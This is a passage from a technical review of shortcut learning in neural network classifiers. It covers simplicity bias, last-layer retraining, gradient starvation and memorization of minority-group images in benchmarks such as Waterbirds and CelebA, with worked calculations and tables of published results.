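| Dataset | Simple feature | Complex features | AUC after swapping the simple feature | AUC after swapping all complex features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and slabs | One linear feature | 49 five-band slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
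| Slabs only | One five-band slab | 49 seven-band slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | Car or truck | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The ranges cover six networks on each synthetic dataset and four standard image networks, including ResNet50, on MNIST-CIFAR. Networks of the same kind could learn the complex features when the simple feature was removed, reaching 100% accuracy on the slabs, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on cars and trucks. Changing the optimizer, adding dropout, or averaging the outputs of several networks made no difference in the synthetic tests.

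AUC depends only on the order of the logits, so it would still be 1.00 if swapping the complex features had halved every logit. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the distributions of the logits. Swapping the complex features left the distribution essentially unchanged, while swapping the simple feature shuffled the logits between the classes.

About half of the swaps on MNIST-CIFAR put a truck under a zero or a car under a one. If the label refers to the vehicle, these are minority-group images. If the network had been less confident on them, half of the distribution would have moved towards zero. The researchers stopped training once the training loss fell below 0.01, which for cross-entropy corresponds to a confidence of 0.99. Networks that reached this threshold were therefore probably about that confident on the minority-group images too.

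In the running example, when the bird and background conflict, the log-odds shrink by twice the bird's term. If the network doesn't respond to the bird, that term is 0, so the log-odds are 6 on water and −6 on land, and confidence is 0.998 in both cases. A contradicting feature can lower confidence only if the output depends on it. Shah and colleagues make the same point, and add that methods for detecting unfamiliar data from a network's logits or probabilities may fail for this reason.

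MNIST-CIFAR is an extreme case, because the digit and the vehicle correspond to the same label in every training image. Nothing in the data indicates which of them the label refers to, and a network can classify every training image correctly using only the digit.

Another experiment more closely resembles a real shortcut because the simple feature is less reliable than the complex ones. For a tenth of the examples, the linear feature lies in a narrow zone around zero and carries no information, so a classifier that uses it alone can reach at most 95% accuracy. A classifier that uses any one of the 49 seven-band slabs can reach 100%. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks. The best versions still reached only 94–95% on test data, and swapping the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance.

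The 95% is similar to the share of Waterbirds training images whose background matches the bird. But when the simple feature fails here, it is ambiguous, so a network that relies on it should often be unsure, whereas in Waterbirds a forest behind a waterbird is strong evidence for the wrong class.

### Simplicity as dependence on a few directions

Shah and colleagues point out that a network that used all the features would have its boundary much farther from the data. This seems to conflict with the idea that gradient descent favors the shortcut by maximizing the margin. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) help resolve this conflict in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They study an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy on data in which one input separates the classes linearly and the others can do so only with a nonlinear boundary.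 If training converges, it converges to the network with the largest margin, which uses only the linear input.

Shah and colleagues measure the margin as distance in input space, while Morwani and colleagues measure it as the smallest log-odds a network can guarantee for a fixed total weight size. A banded feature takes several hidden units to compute, so it yields less output for the same weight. However, the theorem requires the gap in the linear input to be at least as large as the spacing between the bands, so the simple feature must also be strong.

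Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias as a property of the trained network rather than of the feature. A network has this bias if its output depends almost entirely on a few directions in the input space, even though another network could classify well using the remaining directions. Researchers can test for this on real photographs, even though they can't count the linear pieces needed to separate waterbirds from landbirds.

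A small network trained on the 2,048 features that an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 computes for Waterbirds images relied mostly on three directions in that feature space. Swapping the components along those directions between images lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 62.5%, about what randomly pairing predictions with labels would give in a dataset of mostly landbirds. Swapping everything else lowered accuracy only to 91.5%.

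The logits were less stable than the accuracy. Swapping everything outside the three directions changed them by about 25%. If log-odds of −5 shrank by that much, to −3.75, the confidence would drop from 0.993 to 0.977. The output therefore depends somewhat on the other directions, though the effect on confidence would be small. Morwani and colleagues also didn't identify what the three directions represent. They may carry information about the bird as well as the background, so the experiment doesn't show that the network classifies images without using the bird.

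### Retraining only the last layer

The main evidence that real networks learn more than the shortcut comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. They trained a network in the standard way, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds, this takes only 133 images per group. If a new last layer corrects the minority-group errors, the frozen layers must already have encoded information about the bird.

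| Dataset | Initial weights | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ImageNet | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | ImageNet | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Waterbirds | Random | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA | Random | 39.8% | 85.0% |

With ImageNet weights, the new last layer did about as well as group DRO, which reached 91.4% and 88.9%. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues then also retrained the last layer of group DRO networks. On Waterbirds, retraining improved the standard network from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network stayed at about 90%. So group DRO seems to help mainly by weighting the features better, not by learning better ones.

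Covering the background gives a similar result. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images, with the usual 95% of backgrounds matching the bird type. Its accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained without any minority images.

These networks therefore use the bird but give it too little weight. A network that used only the background would misclassify nearly every minority image, but these networks classified many of them correctly even before retraining. This affects confidence because a conflict between the bird and the background reduces the log-odds when the core term isn't zero. The most confident errors should then occur on images where the bird is hard to recognize and contributes little. Kirichenko and colleagues measured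 accuracy, so their results don't show how confident the networks were before or after retraining.

The Waterbirds result also depends heavily on ImageNet pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% by fitting a last layer to features that had never been trained on Waterbirds. When the network started from random weights, retraining the last layer reached only 53.9%, barely above chance, so that network had learned very little about birds that a last layer could use. Its 6.9% before retraining is close to the blindness seen in the synthetic data. CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images, gives better evidence that standard training on data with a shortcut can teach the core feature.

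Kirichenko and colleagues also retested the stacked digits and vehicles, using networks with random initial weights. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, the network got 0% of the worst group right, as Shah and colleagues would predict. At match rates of 99% and 95%, a retrained last layer recognized the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. Features learned for digits can't explain these results, because a control network trained only on digits, with a last layer fitted to classify the vehicles, scored 61.4%. At a match rate of 100%, retraining did no better than this control. The network therefore encoded the vehicle when only 1% of training images were mismatched, but hardly did so when every image matched.

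Retraining the last layer doesn't always recover this much. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on stylized pictures, its share of shape-based answers in the cue-conflict test rose only from 21% to 34%, much less than with full training on those pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also applied the method to medical images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, they conclude that the retrained network remains susceptible to shortcuts, even though retraining can improve its worst-group accuracy.

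### Why the last layer prefers the shortcut

The last layer is linear, so if a linear rule can predict both the bird and the background from its inputs, the two features are equally simple there by Shah and colleagues' measure. Simplicity may explain which features the earlier layers produce and how strongly, but not why the last layer underweights a bird feature that is already in its inputs.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of that of the majority groups, separately for the original training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining the last layer on the held-out data clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when those data were better balanced than the training data. When both were equally unbalanced, retraining did no better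 than standard training. The measurements didn't support the researchers' initial suspicion of neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point.

So a last layer trained from scratch on good features still comes to rely on the shortcut if the data are unbalanced. This fits the explanations based on match rates and feature size better than the one based on simplicity. In Puli and colleagues' task, for example, the shortcut and the core feature are both linear, and the model relies on the larger one.

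Hill and colleagues also found evidence against the strictest form of the margin explanation. The retrained last layers hadn't reached the maximum-margin direction even after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin on the held-out data predicted its test accuracy poorly. On Waterbirds, the correlation between the two was below 0.3 for every group.

### Shortcuts that are no simpler than the object

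If networks use backgrounds because backgrounds are simpler than birds, a network trained to classify the background should rely little on the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by reversing the Waterbirds task. Both networks in the table started from ImageNet weights, and bird type matched the background in 95% of their training images.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy with the shortcut removed |
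|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the bird | Background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Classify the background | Bird | 77.4% | 93.1% |

The two shortcuts did nearly the same damage. A fixed ranking by simplicity doesn't explain both rows, because each feature would have to be simpler than the other. Pretraining complicates the comparison, because ImageNet labels are object categories and may have made birds unusually easy for this network to recognize.

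Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, call a feature simple if it varies little and networks learn it early. They built two versions of a four-class image dataset, one with a shortcut that networks learn quickly and one with a more varied shortcut that they learn more slowly. Standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 21.9% with the fast shortcut and 29.3% with the slow one, while average accuracy was about 96% in both. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to only 67–68%. A shortcut can do harm without being especially simple, but networks learned both shortcuts faster than the core feature, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the shortcut is slower to learn.

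If simplicity is defined by learning speed, it depends on the network as well as the data. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that difficulty, which they measure by a network's test accuracy, also depends on both. They had various models distinguish pairs of classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and the hardest pairs differed from model to model. The distance between the average images of two classes hardly predicted ResNet-18's accuracy on them.

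Bell and Sagun also combined an easy pair and a hard pair into one balanced two-class task without a shortcut. The accuracy gap between the pairs was larger than when they trained a separate network on each. Low worst-group accuracy alone therefore doesn't prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut. Blond men in CelebA, for example, may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the correlation between gender and hair color.

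These broader definitions apply to real photographs, but they explain less than a count of linear pieces does. If "simple" just means "learned early", simplicity can't explain why a network learns the background first. The order of learning could still explain the errors if learning one feature early holds back the other. Joshi and colleagues argue that once the shortcut classifies most of each class correctly, the network doesn't go on to learn the core feature.

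## Gradient starvation

Joshi and colleagues' claim that a network stops learning about the object once the shortcut works follows from how cross-entropy weighs training images. With m again standing for the log-odds of the true class, the slope of the loss is

d(loss)/dm = −1 / (1 + exp(m)) = −(1 − probability of the true class).

Each image therefore influences the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong class. In the running example, a majority image with log-odds of 7 contributes 0.0009. A minority training image that the network hasn't yet fitted, with log-odds of −5, contributes 0.993, about 1,100 times as much.

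Suppose 95 of 100 training images have a matching background. All 100 push the core weight up, because the bird always matches the label. At the start of training, each image contributes 0.5 to that push, for a total of 50. With the log-odds of the running example, the total is only 5.1, and the five minority images supply 98% of it. The network already classifies the other 95 images confidently by their backgrounds, so it learns almost nothing more from the birds in them and keeps relying on the background.

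These log-odds can't last, however, while the minority images remain misclassified and pull the background weight down.

### From frequent features to strong ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their model, every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction f also contains a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least p of belonging to it. Under some further assumptions, they prove that the network then gives an example with only the second feature log-odds of at most f × log(p / (1 − p)) of belonging to the class.

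| Share of examples with the second feature | Maximum confidence from that feature alone, training to 0.99 | Same, training to 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Frequency alone accounts for this bound. If gradients never shrank, the second feature's weight would grow f times as fast as the first's. Gradient starvation pushes the second feature's weight below the bound, because examples with both features reach high log-odds sooner and then contribute less to the gradient.

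However, frequency can't explain the errors on Waterbirds. The bird matches the label in every training image and the background in only 95%, so the background should be the starved feature. In an experiment in the same paper, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to tell them apart. It classified all similarly altered test images correctly, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. This doesn't settle the matter either, because brightness matched the label in every training image, so the network had no minority-group images to learn from.

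Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, therefore considered a feature's strength. They treat the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that becomes accurate for extremely wide networks (the "neural tangent kernel" regime). A matrix then records how much each weight affects each training image's log-odds. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into orthogonal features. Feature j has a strength s_j and appears in image i with weight u_ij. The network's response to the feature, z_j, is the sum of the images' log-odds, each multiplied by u_ij. With weight decay of strength λ, the response at the minimum of the training loss is

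z_j = (s_j² / λ) × Σ u_ij (1 − p_i),

where p_i is the probability of image i's true class. The terms in the sum are the gradient sizes from the start of this section, weighted by how much of the feature each image contains.

By their definition, feature 1 starves feature 2 if increasing s₁² lowers z₂ at this minimum. Their theorem covers two classes and two features, where feature 1 is stronger and the two are slightly coupled, so that an image that mainly contains feature 2 also contains a little of feature 1. In that case, to first order in the coupling,

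dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0.

A stronger feature 1 raises the probability of the true class on that image, which leaves less gradient for feature 2.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. One of the paper's illustrations has two images, feature weights of 0.8 and 0.6 in absolute value, and a second feature of strength 2. Solving for the minimum with λ = 1 shows that increasing the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 raises the response to it from 1.46 to 3.62 and lowers the response to the second feature from 0.21 to 0.16.

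The definition also describes the end of training, not the path to it. A linearized network with weight decay has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches whichever feature it learns first. So in this theory, learning the background first can't permanently stop the network from using the bird. The bird loses influence because a strong background feature fits the images with smaller weights, which is close to the margin explanation.

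### A confident boundary that ignores one feature

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the effect with two crescent-shaped clusters of points, one for each class. When no straight line separates the crescents, a small network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the crescents are shifted slightly so that a straight line just fits between them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate. Its training loss is nearly zero and its predictions are very confident, although the boundary runs very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a change of optimizer did not restore the curved boundary. The researchers note that such a network can confidently classify a point unlike anything in the training data.

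They also measured confidence directly on Colored MNIST, where the color of a digit matched its label in 80–90% of training images. When they removed the digits and left only misleading colors, a standard network was right 9.4% of the time, and the average entropy of its predictions was 0.00, which means probabilities very close to 1. A color that matches the label at most 90% of the time doesn't warrant such confidence. (Their remedy is to penalize large logits.)

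### Starvation without simplicity, and simplicity without starvation

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to learn simple functions, whereas in starvation, progress on one feature removes the training signal for another, an effect that depends on the loss. Either can occur without the other. In Shah and colleagues' proof, the examples' gradients on the complex feature cancel from the first step, while each example still has a full-sized gradient. In Puli and colleagues' task, the shortcut and the core feature are equally simple, but the shortcut is larger and fits most examples with a small weight.

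A linearized network trained with squared error learns orthogonal features independently. Pezeshki and colleagues contrast this with cross-entropy, where learning one feature affects how the network learns the others, and conjecture that squared error makes networks more robust because it avoids gradient starvation. But a bird and its background are not orthogonal features, because the type of bird matches the type of background in most training images.

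*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* calculates what this agreement does at the start of training. Its linearized network processes the core feature and the shortcut with separate weights, so the two can affect each other only through the gradient sizes they share. If their strengths are β_c and β_s, the core term initially grows at a rate of β_c/2, whatever the strength of the shortcut. That rate then declines at a speed of

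(β_c² + β_c β_s q²) / 8,

where q is twice the match rate minus one. The second term is the starvation. With strengths of 1 and 6 and a match rate of 95%, the decline is 0.73, compared with 0.125 if there were no shortcut.

In the same example, the log-odds of majority images rise at a rate of 3.2 and immediately begin to slow, as the paper proves they always do. The log-odds of minority images fall at a rate of 2.2, with a positive acceleration of 4.0. The paper calls this "minority acceleration", but the network is still moving towards the wrong answer, only more slowly as the shortcut saturates.

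These formulas hold only at the first instant of training. Squared error would produce the same starvation term, up to a constant factor, because its gradients also shrink as an image's output approaches its target. The two losses differ later, when squared error pushes an output that overshoots the target back toward it, while cross-entropy keeps pushing the output further.

The paper also tracks a ResNet50's average logits on real images as it trains on Waterbirds, both for whole images of landbirds on land and for the birds and backgrounds of those images separately. The background logits levelled off much sooner than the bird logits, which shows that the network learned the background first. Showing that the background hindered learning of the bird would require a comparison with a network trained on images without backgrounds.

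### Generative classifiers as a test

If vanishing gradients are the problem, a training objective that keeps supplying gradients should help. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier learns the probability of an image given a label and then applies Bayes' theorem, so it still has to model the bird after it has modeled the forest background. For photographs, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and chose the label that let the model remove noise most accurately. They trained all networks from random weights.

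| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.8% | 32.2% | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| Standard, with classes balanced | 90.8% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 68.9% |
| Generative | 96.8% | 79.4% | 91.2% | 69.4% |

The improvement on Waterbirds is large. On CelebA, the generative classifier did hardly better than an ordinary one trained with balanced classes.

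Li and colleagues also measured gradient sizes, but on the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments rather than on images. In the ordinary classifier, the gradients from majority examples soon vanished, while those from minority examples began high and declined later. In the generative classifier, the two groups' gradients stayed about equal and rose slightly. The first result confirms that an ordinary classifier stops learning from majority examples. The second is weaker evidence that a generative classifier keeps learning from both groups, because it can always make an example a little more probable, so its gradients would persist even if they did nothing to improve classification.

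Another of their experiments suggests that a lasting gradient isn't enough. They trained an ordinary text classifier to model the text as well as predict the label, but the text modeling didn't depend on the label. This added objective also keeps providing gradient, yet worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without it and 61.4% for the generative classifier. The additional signal apparently has to connect the features to the label.

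They also compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that calculates its weights from class averages and covariances. On synthetic data, linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until it had thousands. Vanishing gradients can't fully explain this difference, because linear discriminant analysis doesn't use gradient descent. The researchers attribute its success to the greater weight it gives features that vary little within a class. When they made the core feature noisier, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both average and minority-group accuracy. The generative results are therefore consistent with gradient starvation but don't isolate its effect, and the experiments measured accuracy, not confidence.

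### When the features themselves are learned

The linearized theory leaves out feature learning. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) explains that a linearized network's features are fixed by its architecture, whatever the data. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) partly disagrees and proposes a definition under which features do change during training in the linearized regime. But the starvation theorem uses fixed features, so it can show that a network gives too little weight to a bird detector but can't show that a shortcut prevents the detector from forming.

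LaBonte and Muthukumar avoid the approximation. In their two-layer network, the weights on both features at first grow in proportion to their own size, and at similar rates. The shortcut gets a much larger initial push, so the gap between them widens. The shortcut suppresses the core feature only later, slowing its growth by a factor of about exp(m), where m is the typical log-odds of a majority image. At log-odds of 7, the core feature grows about a thousand times more slowly.

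Their proof also confirms that the network is about as confident on minority images as on majority ones, since the two groups' log-odds cluster around values of opposite sign and similar size. By the end of the period the proof covers, that size is roughly log log d for d inputs. For a million inputs this is 2.6, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.93.

The proof doesn't cover a fixed minority share. For that case, LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a simplified version with one neuron. The shortcut's log-odds settle where the gradients from the two groups balance, and the core feature then slowly catches up. The times below are sums of step sizes, starting from a core weight of 0.01.

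| Minority share | Log-odds from the shortcut | Confidence in minority-group errors | Time until the core feature catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.95 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.999 | 404 |

A smaller minority group makes the errors more confident and longer-lasting. But the confidence is only as high as the match rate justifies. Starvation can explain why the core term stays small, but not why the shortcut term reaches 6 at a match rate of 95%.

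Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, also found that shortcuts delay learning of the core feature but don't block it permanently. They trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s, with the core feature and the shortcut computed from separate parts of the string. The networks learned the core feature later when the shortcut was simpler or the match rate was higher, and the delay grew sharply once the match rate passed a threshold. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. But at a match rate of 99%, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

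These networks were trained on new examples at every step, so new minority examples kept supplying the training signal that majority examples no longer gave. Qiu and colleagues found that when data was limited, slower learning of the core feature led to worse performance. A network trained on a fixed set of photographs is given the same few minority images repeatedly, and once it has memorized them, their gradients vanish too.

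## Memorizing the minority examples

A network can classify every training image correctly and still rely on backgrounds if it memorizes the exceptions individually. In the running example, the bird and the background together give a waterbird in a forest log-odds of −5. Suppose the network has memorized one such training photograph by a branch in it, and the branch adds 12 to the log-odds (instead of the 8 assumed earlier). That photograph then reaches 7, the same as a waterbird on water, while a new photograph without the branch stays at −5.

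The training loss is the same for both ways of reaching 7. Once the network has reached 7 by using the branch, the photograph contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so training does little to increase the weight on the bird.

### Larger networks and worse errors

A network is overparameterized if it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training image, which makes memorizing easy. The running example borrows its linear model from a 2020 paper on overparameterization by Sagawa and colleagues. They trained models of increasing size and divided each image's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that all groups counted equally. For CelebA, they used a ResNet10, a smaller relative of ResNet50, and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they turned the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet18 into 1 to 10,000 random features and fitted a logistic regression to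 them.

| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Large networks | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit every image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew. The large models had their highest test error on blond men and on waterbirds on land, each the smallest group in its dataset, even though they classified every training image from those groups correctly.

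This trend holds for reweighted training, but with standard training, worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds regardless of model size. A small network can't memorize the minority images, and standard training lets it misclassify them because they contribute so little to the average loss. Memorization therefore isn't necessary for the errors. It matters more for their confidence, because misclassified training images limit the scale of the logits until the network fits them.

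To help isolate the cause, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 examples, each with 100 core inputs (the label plus noise of variance 100) and 100 shortcut inputs (the shortcut plus noise of variance 1). The shortcut matched the label in 90% of the examples. The lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit all the examples, while large models levelled off at around 55%. When the researchers replaced the shortcut inputs with pure noise, or made the groups equal in size, the large models did best. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only if the majority was large enough and the shortcut was informative enough relative to the core feature.

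They argue that training favors the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorize. The average of the 100 core inputs has the wrong sign for 16% of the 3,000 examples, so a classifier that relies on it must memorize about 480. The average of the shortcut inputs identifies the shortcut almost perfectly, so a classifier that relies on it must memorize only about 300, the number of examples for which the shortcut is wrong. If the groups were the same size, the shortcut would be wrong for 1,500.

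### What memorizing costs

Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this using the linear model with one core input, one shortcut input and many inputs of pure noise. If there are enough noise inputs, the noise in any two examples is almost orthogonal. The classifier can then memorize one example by raising its score without affecting any other's. Raising a score by u this way adds u²/σ² to the squared norm of the weights, where σ² is the total variance of the noise inputs.

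Gradient descent tends towards the smallest-norm classifier that gives every training example a score of at least 1, so the two rules compete on price. For some positive constants A, B and C, the proof shows that

some classifier that ignores the core feature has ‖w‖² ≤ A + B × (minority examples) / σ²,

every classifier that ignores the shortcut has ‖w‖² ≥ C × (all examples) / σ².

Suppose 50 of 1,000 examples are from the minority, σ² = 1, the core feature has noise of variance 1, and the shortcut has no noise. A shortcut weight of 1 gives every majority example the required score and every minority example −1. Raising the 50 minority scores by 2 adds 50 × 4 = 200 to the 1 from the shortcut weight, for a total of 201. Relying on the core feature instead leaves a large fraction of the 1,000 examples short of the required score, and the total is about 460 even with the best core weight. This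 is geometric skew again, with the noise inputs used to fit the minority examples.

The full theorem also covers classifiers that mix the two features. Under its conditions, a sufficiently overparameterized maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group, with high probability. Without the noise inputs, a reweighted classifier can keep that error below a quarter. The theorem requires a nearly noise-free shortcut, at least 100 minority examples, and a minority share of at most 1 in 2,001. The last two conditions together require more than 200,000 training examples. Waterbirds has 4,795 images and a minority share of 5%, so the theorem doesn't cover datasets like it, and the evidence for them comes from the simulations and experiments.

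### From a wrong answer to a confident one

The theorem bounds the error rate but not the confidence. Sagawa and colleagues rescale the weights to length 1, which leaves every predicted class unchanged but discards the size of the logits. A classifier that gave every minority image log-odds of −0.01 for the correct class would satisfy the theorem with a confidence of only 0.5025 in its wrong predictions.

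A wrong logit is large only if the margin is large and the shortcut term exceeds the core term by a sizable fraction of it. We can calculate this fraction within the model. With very many noise inputs, the same noise levels as above and enough examples for the memorization weights to dominate the total weight norm, the maximum-margin classifier has the core and shortcut weights that minimize the norm of the memorization weights. The size of the margin depends on how long training lasts, so we have to assume a value. The last three columns assume that training has scaled up the weights until the memorized images have log-odds of 7.

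| Minority share | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Log-odds of a typical new minority image | Minority images misclassified | Misclassified with confidence of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.68 | −0.8 | 58% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.84 | −2.6 | 79% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.99 | −5.5 | Nearly 100% | 74% |

At a minority share of 10%, the classifier misclassifies most new minority images, but its confidence on a typical one is only 0.69. At 1%, a typical error has a confidence of 0.996. The choice of scale matters just as much. If training stopped when the memorized images had log-odds of 3, a typical error in the middle row would have a confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.93. So memorization leads to confident errors if the minority is very small or training continues long after the network has fitted it. Otherwise, the errors may have low confidence.

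### Why reweighting fails and subsampling works

If the minority images are given more weight as a remedy, an overparameterized network can lower the weighted loss by memorizing them more strongly. When the log-odds m of the correct label are large, the loss is close to exp(−m), and multiplying it by a weight ω gives exp(−(m − log ω)). On Waterbirds, reweighting makes each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, so each needs roughly log 62, or 4.1, more log-odds to reach the same loss. A slightly larger memorized term provides this, and nothing changes for new images. As the logits grow, the fixed 4.1 becomes negligible, and the classifier tends towards the same maximum-margin separator as without the weights.

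Strong weight decay prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so the example weights keep their effect. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, it greatly improved large reweighted models but did not help standard training. Group DRO needs strong weight decay or early stopping for the same reason.

Subsampling removes majority images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. In the example with 1,000 examples, this leaves 50 majority and 50 minority examples. The shortcut is now useless because it matches the label only half the time, so a classifier that ignores the core feature has to memorize all 100 examples, for a penalty of 100. The penalty for using the core feature is about 47. On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training images, and a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted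 network was the smallest one. It used all the images and had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. With subsampling, larger models did better on both measures.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found a similar contrast when balancing classes, which requires no group labels. On CelebA, sampling the blond images more often or giving them more weight made worst-group accuracy collapse over a long training run, while discarding non-blond images did not. They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the blond men, whom the network sees repeatedly. But on Waterbirds, discarding landbirds to balance the classes cut their number to less than a third, both overall and among the few on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

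Weights do work when the classifier can't fit all the training data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) analyze retraining a last layer on data that no linear classifier can separate. They study rare classes instead of rare groups, and squared error instead of cross-entropy. The best weight for the rare class is larger than the ratio of class sizes, by an amount that depends on the number of features per example. For example, if the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, the best weight is 7, although the class ratio is 4. In this setting, weighting has a lower error than subsampling because it uses all the data.

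### When memorization does harm

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, argue that shortcuts are harmful when combined with memorization. In their demonstration, the shortcut matches the label in 90% of examples and is five times as large as the core feature. When the examples had no inputs unique to each one, the model learned the shortcut first, but the shortcut failed on the minority examples, so the model moved its boundary to the core feature and then classified new minority examples correctly. When such inputs were added, the model used them to fit the minority examples and never moved its boundary to the core feature.

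Their theorem covers both cases in the limit as the number of examples grows and weight decay goes to zero. Unlike in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem, the core feature has no noise, so the proof shows that memorization can displace even a perfect core feature if the shortcut is large enough. Bayat and colleagues conclude that the model "confidently predicts" the class the shortcut indicates, but the proof establishes only that the shortcut term is larger than the core term, a step based on Puli and colleagues' theorem. The confidence therefore again depends on the scale of the weights.

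Some memorization is harmless. In a regression task with noisy targets, Bayat and colleagues varied the strength of the input features unique to each example. When these features were weak, the model learned the true curve and used them only to fit the noise in the targets, so memorization did not harm its predictions on new data. When the features were ten times stronger, the model used them instead of learning the curve. Without them, the model learned a distorted curve that passed through every noisy point.

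To discourage harmful memorization, the researchers use held-out predictions, which can't contain a memorized term. They train two networks on separate halves of the training set and take each image's prediction from the network that wasn't trained on it. They convert these predictions into calibrated probabilities, based on how often such predictions are right, and add the logarithms of those probabilities to the logits while training the final network. If held-out predictions of "landbird" are right 95% of the time, every image with that prediction starts with a logit advantage of 2.9 for "landbird". Because this offset already includes what the background can contribute, the final network gains little by learning the background again and has to learn features of the bird.

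| Training method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Validation only | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Held-out offsets | Validation only | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| Held-out offsets | None | 88.1% | 89.9% |

The reason the method works is less certain. Bayat and colleagues show on a toy problem that shifting the logits, unlike reweighting, changes the classifier that gradient descent tends towards. But the shift in that problem grows with the norm of the weights, while the method's offsets are fixed. At large log-odds, a fixed offset h only multiplies the loss by exp(−h), as reweighting would. The method also stops training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set stops improving, which may be essential to its success.

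The same paper measures memorization by self-influence, the probability a network gives to an image's true class minus the probability it would give if that image were missing from the training set. For the memorized waterbird in the running example, this is 0.999 − 0.007 = 0.992. A score that high requires the probability without the image to be close to zero, so a network trained without it would confidently misclassify it. On Waterbirds, minority images had higher self-influence than majority images under standard training, but the two groups' scores looked similar with the held-out offsets. The researchers estimated the scores with a fast approximation instead of retraining without each image, so their plots can't be converted into a rate of confident errors.

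### Looking for memorized images in trained networks

If the network fits a minority image by memorizing a few of its details, a small disturbance should undo the fit. In the running example, a disturbance that removes more than 7 of the 12 memorized points changes the answer back to "landbird". The score for a waterbird on water has no memorized term, so it can't lose points this way.

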